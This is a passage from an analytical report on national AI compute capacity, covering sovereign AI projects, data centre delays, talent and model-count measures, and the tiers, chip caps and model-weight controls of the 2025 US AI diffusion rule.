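Most governments that want their own AI capacity have much less money than the Emirates. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps an index of sovereign AI projects, defined as government-backed projects with material public investment and an explicit link to national strategic interests. The index, which excludes the United States and China, had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions at its launch in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a newsletter by one of the index's co-authors. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, with data to June, counts 185 projects, 59% of which include infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. Governments announced more infrastructure projects in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2024.

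Disclosed investment is far more concentrated among countries than projects are. The ten largest spenders account for about 90% of it, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's disclosed total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. CNAS describes this as a substantial gap between intent and action.

The gap is probably wider than it looks, because the totals combine early announcements, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. CNAS warns that its sources often do not distinguish between these stages. A large Emirati announcement can therefore outweigh several smaller projects that are already running.

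A project's budget is also a poor measure of its computing power. Abu Dhabi's government cloud has a budget of $3.54 billion and more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bernstein estimates that a rack of 72 such chips costs $5.9 million, including its share of the building, so 4,000 chips should cost about $330 million. Unless the site has many more chips than that, most of the budget must be for other things.

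Many projects are too small to matter for frontier training. A French supercomputer upgrade in the index cost $26 million and has 112 accelerators. Spain's planned health-research centre has a budget of $97 million, which would buy at most about 3,200 H100-equivalents, with nothing left for staff or services. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million, enough for 140. These projects may be very useful to local researchers, but counting them overstates how many countries are approaching the frontier.

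A country in the middle of the distribution that spent $300 million on a single cluster could buy about 10,000 H100-equivalents, more than the 7,900 needed to complete 10^26 FLOP in a year. Most governments divide such a sum among several projects, so an analyst should look for the largest single purchase. Nearly all of these governments would also depend on foreign suppliers. Nvidia provides the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects, and CNAS finds it hard to imagine a project outside China that could do without American technology in the near term.

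### How much of what companies announce gets built

Sightline Climate, a data company, tracked 110 large data centre projects that developers had promised to open in 2025, and 26% of them ran late (Latitude Media, 2026). This is the most direct evidence available on whether developers finish on schedule, but it counts projects rather than gigawatts, so a delay at a huge campus has the same weight as a delay at a small one.

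Sightline found 140 data centre projects planned for 2026, with a combined capacity of at least 16 GW, nearly three times what the industry built in 2025. Only 5 GW was under construction early in 2026. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports no sign of construction on the other 11 GW, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline expected 30–50% of the projects to be late.

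SemiAnalysis disputes this picture. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that most of the missing capacity consisted of speculative plans that were never going to open in 2026, and that the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for sites that they and others lease. This stability does not show that the forecast is accurate, and SemiAnalysis has a commercial reason to criticise rival figures because it sells its own industry data. But its examples support its main point. For instance, one developer announced a 5 GW campus in Texas with 300 MW to open in 2026, and satellite images show no physical progress.

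Sites with funding and customers also run late. In New Jersey, a developer promised the cloud company Nebius 100 MW by the end of 2025 but had about 25 MW running in mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect a campus for Oracle in New Mexico to open in 2029, although Oracle told investors to expect it in the first half of 2027. The campus needs a new gas pipeline, and the state refused to let it cross state land. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes a satellite analysis by the company SynMax, which suggested that about 40% of American sites due in 2026 could be more than three months late. The companies denied this.

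The two sides disagree less than the headlines suggest. A site that is already under construction, with an experienced builder and equipment on order, will probably open within a few months of its planned date, a difference that matters little over two years. A project that has only been announced should count for almost nothing over the same period. Knuhtsen and colleagues note that the time from buying land to delivering a data centre can exceed four years, and they expect most such projects to be delivered in 2028 or later. MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* counts a backlog of 387 projects announced in 2024 and 149 announced in 2023 on which nobody had started building.

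Outsiders can find it hard to tell what stage a project has reached. On 23 November, Epoch AI listed no operating capacity at Stargate UAE, the first 1 GW of the planned 5 GW Emirati campus. That is weak evidence of a delay, because Epoch AI's latest high-resolution satellite image was a year old and it still estimated that the first 200 MW would open in December.

The plans for the other 4 GW are less certain. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. Six people familiar with the campus told Reuters in September that officials were revising the plan, and four of them said it would probably become a network of sites across the country, according to The Straits Times. G42, which leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. Even if all 5 GW is built, spreading it across several sites would make it harder to use for a single training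 run.

### Spending without a commercial return

Investors can drive down a company's share price if they think it is spending too much on AI. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its parent company's earnings and total revenue fell short of expectations. Chittum reports that the shares lost almost 13%, or $500 billion, in a day. The four hyperscalers' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion, according to Fitzgerald. They can still borrow, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. But the companies have to convince lenders and shareholders that the chips will eventually earn back their cost.

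A government may want a model for defence, for independence from foreign suppliers or for its national language, and none of these purposes has to produce revenue. If it is its own customer, it can also run its chips until they break, whereas a company may have to replace working chips because newer ones have driven down the price it can charge. In Epoch AI's cost model, a 1 GW site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

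Waiting also makes training cheaper. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost single-digit millions in 2026. A poor credit rating and a low expected return are therefore weak evidence that a state outside an agreement could not pay for a training run at the low end of the frontier.

A state cut off from chip supplies could still buy some smuggled chips, but its money would buy fewer. By ChinaTalk's median estimate, China has 14 times as many smuggled chips as a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. A smaller state would have fewer smuggling routes and find it harder to hide purchases, so it would have more reason to spend its money before a cut-off.

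## Talent and a record of training large models

A training run needs researchers who design the model, engineers who keep the run going, and workers who build and operate the data centre. Indices of national AI capacity usually combine these three groups into one talent score, even though they need not work in the same country.

Researchers choose the model's design, its data and its training method. They can send their instructions to a cluster on another continent.

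Engineers have to keep a training run going when hardware fails. If each of the 32,000 accelerators in a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP fails once every five years on average, counting failures in its share of the cables and cooling, the cluster will have about 18 failures a day. Any one of them could stop the run, because all the chips work on a single calculation. The engineers' software has to save progress regularly, find the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy. They can do much of this remotely, but somebody on site has to replace the part.

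Data centres also need builders, electricians and cooling technicians, who have to be in the host state. Many of the builders are contractors who leave when the site is finished.

### What the usual measures capture

| Measure | People it mostly captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publications and citations | Researchers, especially at universities | Companies keep much of their best work secret |
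| Patents | Researchers and product developers | Patenting habits differ between countries |
| Degrees | Future researchers and engineers | A degree is no proof of experience with large clusters |
| Where top researchers work | Researchers | Employers may train their models abroad |
| Migration | Mobile researchers and engineers | A change in arrivals takes years to alter the total |
| Job profiles | Engineers as well as researchers | Job titles are vague and inconsistent |

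Measures of research alone can rank countries very differently. Stanford HAI reports that China received 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States 12%, but that the United States accounts for just over half of later citations to AI patents. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, 46 were from the United States and 41 from China, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

Stanford HAI tracks where AI researchers are located using a dataset from the company Zeki, which identifies people by visible work such as papers, data repositories and models. In 2025 the dataset included 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany and 34,370 in the United Kingdom. It excludes China, so a ranking based on it would omit one of the two leading developers of large models.

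Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI authors and inventors per capita, and the United Arab Emirates has slightly more than France. Per-capita figures are useful for comparing education systems, but a training run needs the same number of specialists in a small country as in a large one. In total, France has 18,820 AI authors and inventors, and the Emirates have 3,090.

The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. This decline could eventually weaken American companies, but it is a poor guide to the next two years, because the United States still has more than four times as many AI researchers and developers as any other country in the dataset.

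Workforce estimates are hard to compare because sources define AI occupations differently, so *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) does not combine them into one ranking. Singapore, for example, aims to have 15,000 "AI practitioners" by 2028, while Zeki's data show 6,610 authors and inventors there. Both numbers may be right, but neither measures how many people in Singapore have kept a large cluster running.

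People who have trained large models are the hardest talent to count because most of them work for companies that publish little. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI reports for 2025, and universities produced one. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95.

### Counting trained models

Another approach is to ignore the people and count what they have produced. An organisation that has trained a large model must have had access to enough researchers, engineers and chips, whatever its country's publication record. The result depends heavily on which models count, however:

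| Models counted | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 (Stanford HAI) | 50 | 30 | 1 |
| Models above 10^23 FLOP, to September 2025 (Epoch AI) | 151 | 169 | 9 |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, to mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | 26 | 4 | 0 |

The 10^23 FLOP row comes from Epoch AI's chart data, assuming the chart stacks the countries, as its totals suggest. The 10^25 FLOP row counts the 33 models on Epoch AI's list by the developer's home country. France had two of the remaining models and Saudi Arabia one.

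China has the most models above the lower compute threshold, but the United States leads by more than six to one above the higher one. The lower threshold is a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, and about 32 H100s could reach it in 90 days. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), in its August 2026 update, lists 19 countries and Hong Kong with at least one model above the lower threshold, including Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine. Having trained one is evidence of a competent small team, but weak evidence that the team could manage a run a thousand times larger.

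The count above 10^25 FLOP is closer to the frontier but is more than a year old. China's total is almost certainly higher now, after releases such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026. The count is also uncertain near the threshold. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI may infer training compute from the model's test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might have belonged on the list. Only two of the 33, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and both were American. Eight more American models had no numerical estimate.

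Counts of "frontier models" can use a low threshold. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain that also uses Epoch AI's data, attributes 79 of the 164 "frontier models" of 2025 to Chinese organisations and 68 to American ones. But Epoch AI defines a frontier model in its documentation as one of the five largest by training compute at its release, and marks only 138 in the whole history of its database. The 164 must therefore include many much smaller models. The count is evidence that Chinese organisations release a lot of models, but not that they carry out more of the largest training runs.

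### The developer's home and the place of training

None of these counts records where the training chips were. Epoch AI assigns a model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. Our World in Data uses the location of the authors' institutions, and Stanford HAI counts a model for every country where at least one author's institution is located. Epoch AI's database has fields for the type of chip, the number of chips and the training time, but none for the chips' location.

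The omission could matter most for China, whose companies rent more than a third of their computing power abroad, by ChinaTalk's estimate. If a Chinese company trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, all of these counts would attribute the model to China rather than Malaysia.

Even the developer's home country can be debatable. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. An older summary beside Epoch AI's chart lists 42 British models above 10^23 FLOP, while the more recent data list nine, with 63 classed as multinational, probably because Epoch AI moved Google DeepMind's models to that group. Six of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP are Google's, and counting them as British would put the United Kingdom second, ahead of China, without changing its capacity to host training.

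### British researchers and Malaysian chips

The United Kingdom scores well on research-based measures of talent. It has the fourth-largest number of AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, and 51% of them hold a PhD, the highest share of any country covered. But it has no British-owned frontier laboratory, and its public computing capacity is small. Isambard-AI, a national AI supercomputer in Bristol, draws about 5 MW. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs 130 to 180 MW, 26 to 36 times as much.

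A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 11 MW even when spread over a year. Isambard-AI draws less than that, so it would need well over a year to finish the run, even if it did nothing else. A large site would shorten this time and more British doctorates would not, but the site would face Britain's long wait for a grid connection.

Malaysia is close to the opposite case. It hosts DayOne's large site at Nusajaya, but Our World in Data records no model above 10^23 FLOP for the country. At 40% utilisation, the site's 280,000 H100-equivalents could do that much computing in about 15 minutes. Malaysia became an important host without any record of training large models because foreign companies could bring the money, chips and engineers.

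The United Arab Emirates falls between these cases. An Emirati institute developed the Falcon family of models, so the country has some experience of its own. But *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that much of the hardware expertise behind the country's planned 5 GW campus is American. The country has less than a tenth as many AI authors and inventors as the United Kingdom, but it still attracted Stargate UAE.

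Talent is therefore a poor predictor of where large sites are. It predicts who develops models somewhat better, since the United States leads both lists and Malaysia is missing from the list of developers. But a headcount is unreliable even for that. Germany has far more AI authors and inventors than the United Kingdom but produced no notable model in 2025. South Korea has about a sixth as many as the United Kingdom and produced five notable models, four of them from LG's research arm. Zeki may undercount South Koreans, or a few experienced teams backed by a rich company may matter more than a large research community. Either way, a record of recent training runs is better evidence of a country's ability to develop models than the number of its researchers.

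### Local and imported expertise

A host state needs few experts of its own while foreign operators run its clusters. If those operators leave, it needs its own people to diagnose a failed network switch, repair the cooling and restart a training run from a saved checkpoint. Talent then matters for hosting models as well as for developing them, and the state is more likely to lack engineers than well-known researchers.

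A site's staff list is more useful for assessing this risk than a publication ranking. The relevant facts are how many engineers are citizens or long-term residents, whether they have administrator access to the machines, and whether a domestic team has completed a large run without outside help. South Korea's recent models suggest it has such teams, although it has no major publicly known AI site. Nothing comparable is known about Malaysia. British staff have experience with Isambard-AI, but a cluster ten times larger would have roughly ten times as many breakdowns.

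A state could also hire foreign engineers individually after their employers had left. *Sovereign by necessity?* observes that AI experts tend to move to the countries with the best pay and computing, but concludes that a state with little AI capability cannot hire a research workforce "at national scale". That seems right for a country that wants to keep pace with the leading companies year after year. But a government that wanted one training run would need only one team. If that team required a few hundred specialists, a country with 3,000 AI authors and inventors might have enough of them or none.

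### Small teams, published methods and AI-written code

Some developments may reduce the need for local experts. Saudi Arabia is the best example in the model counts. It has 3,430 AI authors and inventors, a tenth of the British total, but its state oil company Aramco trained a model that Epoch AI estimates used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That estimate is rough and only just above the threshold, and it does not show how many of the engineers were foreign. Still, no British-owned company is known to have matched the run by mid-2025.

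Published methods also help. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the design of its V3 model in enough detail for others to plan around it. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) uses V3 as the template for a national model in Brazil or Mexico that would take about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Just under 1,000 H100s could complete that run in 90 days. The study calls the result "strategically sufficient" but places it below the frontier. It mainly analyzes chips and cost, so it does not test whether a new team could use the published methods successfully. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be more than 30 times larger, and a design that works on 1,000 chips may need considerable engineering to work on 32,000.

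A state can avoid most of the training by starting from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *Sovereign by necessity?* estimates that adapting such a model to a national language or a specialized field costs less than $10 million. Adapting a model takes far fewer experts and chips than training one from scratch, so talent measures and counts of large clusters would miss some states that can do it.

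Efficiency is a more doubtful argument for small teams. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. The institute achieved this by removing duplicates from its training data and selecting the data carefully. This work takes skill, so the example shows expertise replacing computing power, which is little help to a state with plenty of chips and few experts.

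AI models can write much of the software for a training run, so a small team can do work that once took a larger one. The team still needs people who can recognise when the software is wrong, because a mistake in a large run can waste weeks of computing. A state can also lose access to the best models. In June 2026 the US government required licences for foreign access to Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company temporarily disabled them for everyone. A state outside an agreement on frontier AI would be safer relying on open-weight models it had already downloaded, because no foreign government could switch them off.

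Leading companies' spending suggests that experts remain valuable. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff, and describes the leading laboratories' know-how as something "money alone does not buy". But it accepts that a determined state can always build last year's model. According to the assessments that Prabhakar and colleagues cite, leading Chinese developers were three to eight months behind the best American models in mid-2026, so methods evidently spread quickly to countries with experienced teams. A country without such teams would probably take longer, though each new open-weight release leaves it with less catching up to do.

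## The three country tiers of the 2025 US AI diffusion rule

A state with enough electricity, money and engineers still needs accelerators. US export law covers most of the advanced ones, including chips that foreign factories make with American technology. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US government used this law to sort every country into three groups. The groups mostly reflect how far Washington trusted each country to keep chips away from China, although they look like an official ranking of potential host states.

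The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Since October 2022, BIS had tried to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from China, and later from other countries it considered dangerous. The rule added limits on large quantities going to almost every other country, because developers need large clusters of chips to train the most advanced models. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply until 15 May.

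### Members and reasons

The rule defines the groups by lists, which lawyers and analysts soon called tiers.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | United States, Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan, United Kingdom | No licence for companies from these countries, if they make certain promises |
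| Tier 2 | Every country not in Tier 1 or Tier 3 | Small orders without a licence, larger ones up to a national cap, and more for authorised companies |
| Tier 3 | Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

The law firm Perkins Coie's guide *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) lists 22 embargoed countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* also includes Myanmar.

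BIS placed countries in Tier 1 because their governments had taken measures against diversion, which is the transfer of chips to users the United States wants to exclude, and because they had an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI in the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS kept its existing strict rules for Tier 3. Tier 2 contained all remaining countries and had no criterion of its own.

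Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Portugal and Greece were all in Tier 2 despite belonging to NATO. CSIS infers that an alliance was not enough for Tier 1 and that Washington also wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement resembled its own. CSIS suggests that other countries were placed in Tier 2 for different reasons: India for its tradition of nonalignment, Switzerland for its tradition of neutrality, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates because they are outside Western intelligence-sharing arrangements.

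The rule's restrictions depended on a company's home country as well as the location of its data centre. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany fell under the Tier 3 policy. A Polish company's data centre in Germany did not qualify for the Tier 1 exemption, so the company would have needed a licence for any large order.

### Converting the limits into chips

The rule sets its limits in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power that US export controls use:

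```
TPP of a chip = peak speed (trillions of operations per second)
                × number of bits in each number it works on
```

If a chip can process numbers of several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest value among them. An H100 performs about 989.4 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,830. On 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the number of bits halves, which gives the same result. The TPP of an order or a whole country is the sum of its chips' TPPs. The limits applied to chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to somewhat slower chips with high performance relative to their area.

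| Limit | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Tier 2 country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| The same cap with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Authorised company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Authorised company in one country, end of 2025 | 1,583 million | 100,000 |
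| Authorised company in one country, end of 2026 | 4,273 million | 270,000 |
| Authorised company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

The country cap covered all three years combined. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its cap and would then refuse them. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the regulatory text, chips exported before 2025 did not count towards the cap. A government could raise its country's cap by up to 100% by assuring the United States that it would protect the chips. In AGORA's copy, the list of countries that had given this assurance is empty.

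Small orders did not count towards the cap either. The exporter had to ship directly to the buyer and notify BIS. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not increase its allowance by creating subsidiaries. A single buyer that used its full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have had about 5,100 H100s, enough to complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 19 months. Twenty unrelated buyers could have imported 34,000 H100s between them in one year, but the exemption did not allow them to transfer the chips to a common owner.

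### Authorisations for companies

BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that chips for companies with a special authorisation would not count towards the country cap. A Tier 2 country could therefore host far more than 50,000 H100s if BIS authorised the companies that owned them.

A company from a Tier 1 country could apply for a universal authorisation, which let it build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. In return, it had to accept limits on where it put its chips:

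- At least 75% of its AI computing power had to stay in Tier 1 countries.
- No single country outside Tier 1 could have more than 7%.
- An American company had to keep at least 50% in the United States.

These percentages covered everything the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. They did not apply to a Tier 1 company that never sought the authorisation, but such a company would have needed licences for large orders in Tier 2.

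Any company from outside Tier 3 could instead apply for a national authorisation, which was valid in one country. Its limit started at 40,000 H100-equivalents and was to rise to 320,000 in 2027. Several companies could each have this allocation in the same country. Applicants had to meet requirements on cybersecurity, staff vetting and supply chains, and four government departments would review each application. CSIS expected approval to be harder for Tier 2 companies, many of which use Chinese networking equipment.

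The percentage limits allowed the largest companies to place a lot of computing in a single Tier 2 country. By Epoch AI's estimate, 7% of Google's computing at the end of 2025 was about 350,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the country cap and enough to complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in under three months. A Tier 2 country could therefore have had enough hardware on its territory for a frontier run, under an American company's control. CSIS reads the rule as reserving frontier training for Tier 1 countries, so other conditions might still have kept the run itself elsewhere.

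Smaller companies had much less room under the 7% limit. CSIS thought that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably put more than 7% of the company's computing power there. The British company Nscale would have had a similar problem at its site in Sines, Portugal, which Epoch AI projects will have 470,000 H100-equivalents by September 2027. Under a universal authorisation, Nscale would have needed about 6.7 million worldwide to keep the site within 7%. A national authorisation would have allowed only 320,000 there.

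### The control on model weights

A country without a large cluster can still obtain a frontier model by copying its weights. The rule therefore required a licence to export the weights of any model trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, unless the developer had published them. BIS would normally refuse a licence for companies from outside Tier 1. Tier 1 companies could store the weights in any country outside Tier 3 without a licence if the facility met security standards.

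The control also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law. A Tier 2 company that completed a run of 10^26 FLOP on its own H100s would have needed US permission to send the weights to another country. Companies from outside Tier 1 could not easily avoid the limits by renting chips, because buyers that used the Tier 1 exemption had to promise not to rent those companies enough computing power for such a run.

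BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already in use around the world and government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities much easier. It exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less compute than a developer would need to match the best open model, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

BIS acknowledged that training compute was only a proxy for capability, and the proxy has since become less accurate. Anthropic says most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, so the control would not have covered their weights.

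### Trust and physical capacity

Neither of BIS's reasons for placing a country in Tier 1 involves electricity, construction, capital or existing data centres. Tier 2 included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates, along with Yemen and Kyrgyzstan, and each had the same cap of about 50,000 H100s. That many chips need about 70 MW, but Kyrgyzstan has only 5 MW of data centre capacity.

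The tiers placed some countries in the reverse order of their physical capacity. The Netherlands and Ireland were in Tier 1, although their grids have little room for new data centres. The United Arab Emirates was in Tier 2 but came first in Carnegie's ranking of ten countries. China, which has far more AI computing than most Tier 1 members, was in Tier 3.

The tiers are a poor measure of national capacity, since they would have placed New Zealand above China. They are better evidence about future chip supplies, because a strictly enforced cap would have limited what a country could build. The effect would also have depended on who was building. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose most because so much of its planned capacity was for Chinese companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The rule would have affected a country much less if its data centres belonged to American hyperscalers.

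### What 50,000 H100s could train

CSIS describes the rule's stated objective as keeping Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which it puts at 10^26 FLOP. The country cap would not have guaranteed this. At 40% utilisation:

```
50,000 H100s × 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 2 × 10^19 per second
10^26 / (2 × 10^19) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days
```

On paper, the cap allowed a training run at the rule's own threshold for advanced models in about two months. A cluster at the standard cap would take 77 days at 30% utilisation and 46 days at 50%. A country with the doubled cap could have finished the run in 29 days.

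CSIS's wording is close to BIS's but combines two passages. BIS used the phrase "one generation" for the allocations to nationally authorised companies, which it said were about 12 months behind the clusters needed for the most advanced models. It said only that buyers under the country cap could develop models "short of the frontier". BIS evidently meant the cap to be the stricter limit, but whether it would have been stricter depends on how fast the frontier moved.

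The company allocations grew roughly threefold a year, from 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 120,000 a year later and 320,000 in early 2027. If each allocation was 12 months behind the frontier, BIS believed a frontier cluster had 40,000 H100-equivalents in early 2024 and would have 320,000 by early 2026. On that schedule, a cluster of 50,000 was a little under a year behind the frontier when the rule appeared and would be more than three and a half years behind by the end of 2027.

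Estimates of training compute lead to a similar conclusion. Perkins Coie estimated that 10^26 FLOP was about double the compute used to train the most advanced models in January 2025. If the largest runs had then grown four to five times a year, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite, they would have reached 3 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2027. A cluster of 50,000 H100s would need five to ten years for a run of that size. Because the cap was fixed, it would have become more restrictive every year without any action by BIS.

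The frontier has moved more slowly than that. At the end of 2026, frontier training runs still use about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. A country that had filled its cap of 50,000 H100s could match the low end of that range in 58 days and the high end in 19 months. Because the cap didn't limit how long the chips could run, a government could have used them for a full year and performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, well beyond the threshold.

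The 58-day figure assumes that all the chips are at one site. The cap was national, and in an ordinary market several cloud companies, universities and government agencies would have shared it. Five separate clusters of 10,000 chips could not easily work together on one training run, and a single cluster would take about 290 days to complete 10^26 FLOP. A government could have avoided this by directing every licence application to one site, since the cap did not limit how many of a country's chips one buyer could hold. However, BIS would have seen the purchase orders and could have refused the licences despite its presumption of approval.

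A country that concentrated its chips in this way would have had few left for experiments. Fifty thousand H100s are less than 4% of the capacity at the four sites that Anthropic alone was using in June 2026. The cap would probably have kept a Tier 2 country from competing with the leading companies. It would have done much less to stop a state outside an agreement on frontier AI from using methods developed elsewhere to complete a single training run that the agreement prohibited.

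### Arguments over the rule

BIS's main argument for worldwide controls was that Chinese companies were evading controls on China alone. It cited public reports that they had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. A worldwide licence requirement would show BIS where large orders were going, and the authorisations would reward companies that accepted security standards. People everywhere could still use American models over the internet. Delaying the spread of the largest clusters would also give governments time to study each generation of models.

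Some Tier 2 countries stood to gain because the rule exempted small orders of advanced chips from licensing. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any purchase. The advocacy group ARI called the framework "an important step forward", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*. In February 2025, the law firm Clifford Chance wrote in its guide *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that the rule appeared to have support in both parties.

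One objection was that the tiers split the European Union's single market, with ten of the 27 members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. A German company could buy chips freely for a site in Germany but needed a licence or an authorisation to build a large one in Poland. Supporters could reply that EU members enforce export controls nationally, so the risk of diversion can differ between them. But goods cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks, so BIS would have had to rely on buyers' promises not to move the chips.

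Critics also feared that the limits would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. This was unlikely in the short term. CSIS judged Huawei to be one or two generations behind Nvidia in both chip performance and manufacturing, and Huawei had a large home market to supply first. CSIS worried more that, over time, Tier 2 governments that resented their position might build a shared set of good-enough technologies outside American control, or rely on open models. The rule's control on model weights exempted open models, and Chinese developers publish many of them.

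Defenders answered that the rule would affect few countries because, according to SemiAnalysis data cited by CSIS, more than 75% of AI data centre capacity was already in Tier 1. CSIS considers this a poor answer for countries such as Malaysia, India and Saudi Arabia, which had planned their AI industries around imported chips. It adds that barring countries from trying is very different from telling them they are unlikely to win. This objection concerns diplomacy and would stand even if the caps had worked as BIS intended.

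The criticism that the caps would quickly become outdated is partly right. The larger problem was that frontier training would need more computing power each year while the cap stayed fixed until the end of 2027, although BIS planned to review the limits for later years annually. Faster chips would reduce the number a country could buy, but not its total computing power by the rule's measure, TPP. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s have the same TPP as about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 GB300s, and presents this as a shrinking allowance. However, TPP uses a chip's best result for numbers of any length, including 4-bit numbers, while training mostly uses 16-bit or 8-bit ones. A newer chip that is exceptionally fast on 4-bit numbers would therefore use up more of the cap than its value for training justifies.

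The rule's complexity was another drawback. Perkins Coie described it as arguably the most complex set of export controls and exemptions BIS had ever issued. CSIS counted 19 requirements for a universal authorisation alone.

### The announcement of May 2025 and the missing repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule. The country caps therefore never restricted anyone, so there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

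The press release did not repeal the rule, although most accounts call this a rescission. The web version announced a rescission, while a PDF dated 12 May used the word "initiated". The department planned to complete the repeal in the Federal Register and issue a replacement later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

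The formal repeal stalled. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post, reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026. The government's regulatory agenda described the rule as rescinding "portions" of the framework and creating a simpler replacement. By 13 March, BIS had withdrawn the rule. In January, BIS (2026) had published another rule that amended a paragraph from the diffusion rule, which implies that the paragraph was still in the regulations then.

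At Senator Elizabeth Warren's request, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the Commerce Department's blanket refusal to enforce the diffusion rule. GAO's decision of 12 May, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluded that the rule "remains legally in effect" and that the refusal was itself a new rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. The department had argued that the press release only began a process and described how it would use its discretion. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) read the decision as meaning that exporters had no legally valid exemption from compliance.

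BIS still enforces a paragraph of the diffusion rule, but only against companies with headquarters in Tier 3 countries. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that the paragraph continues to require licences for these companies wherever they operate. BIS enforces this requirement because it dates from 2023, before the rule. BIS had not published a formal repeal by 17 June 2026, the date of its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). The tiers for most of the world therefore remained in the regulations, although American policy on chip exports had shifted to separate decisions about individual countries and companies.

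## Political alignment and access to chips since the rule

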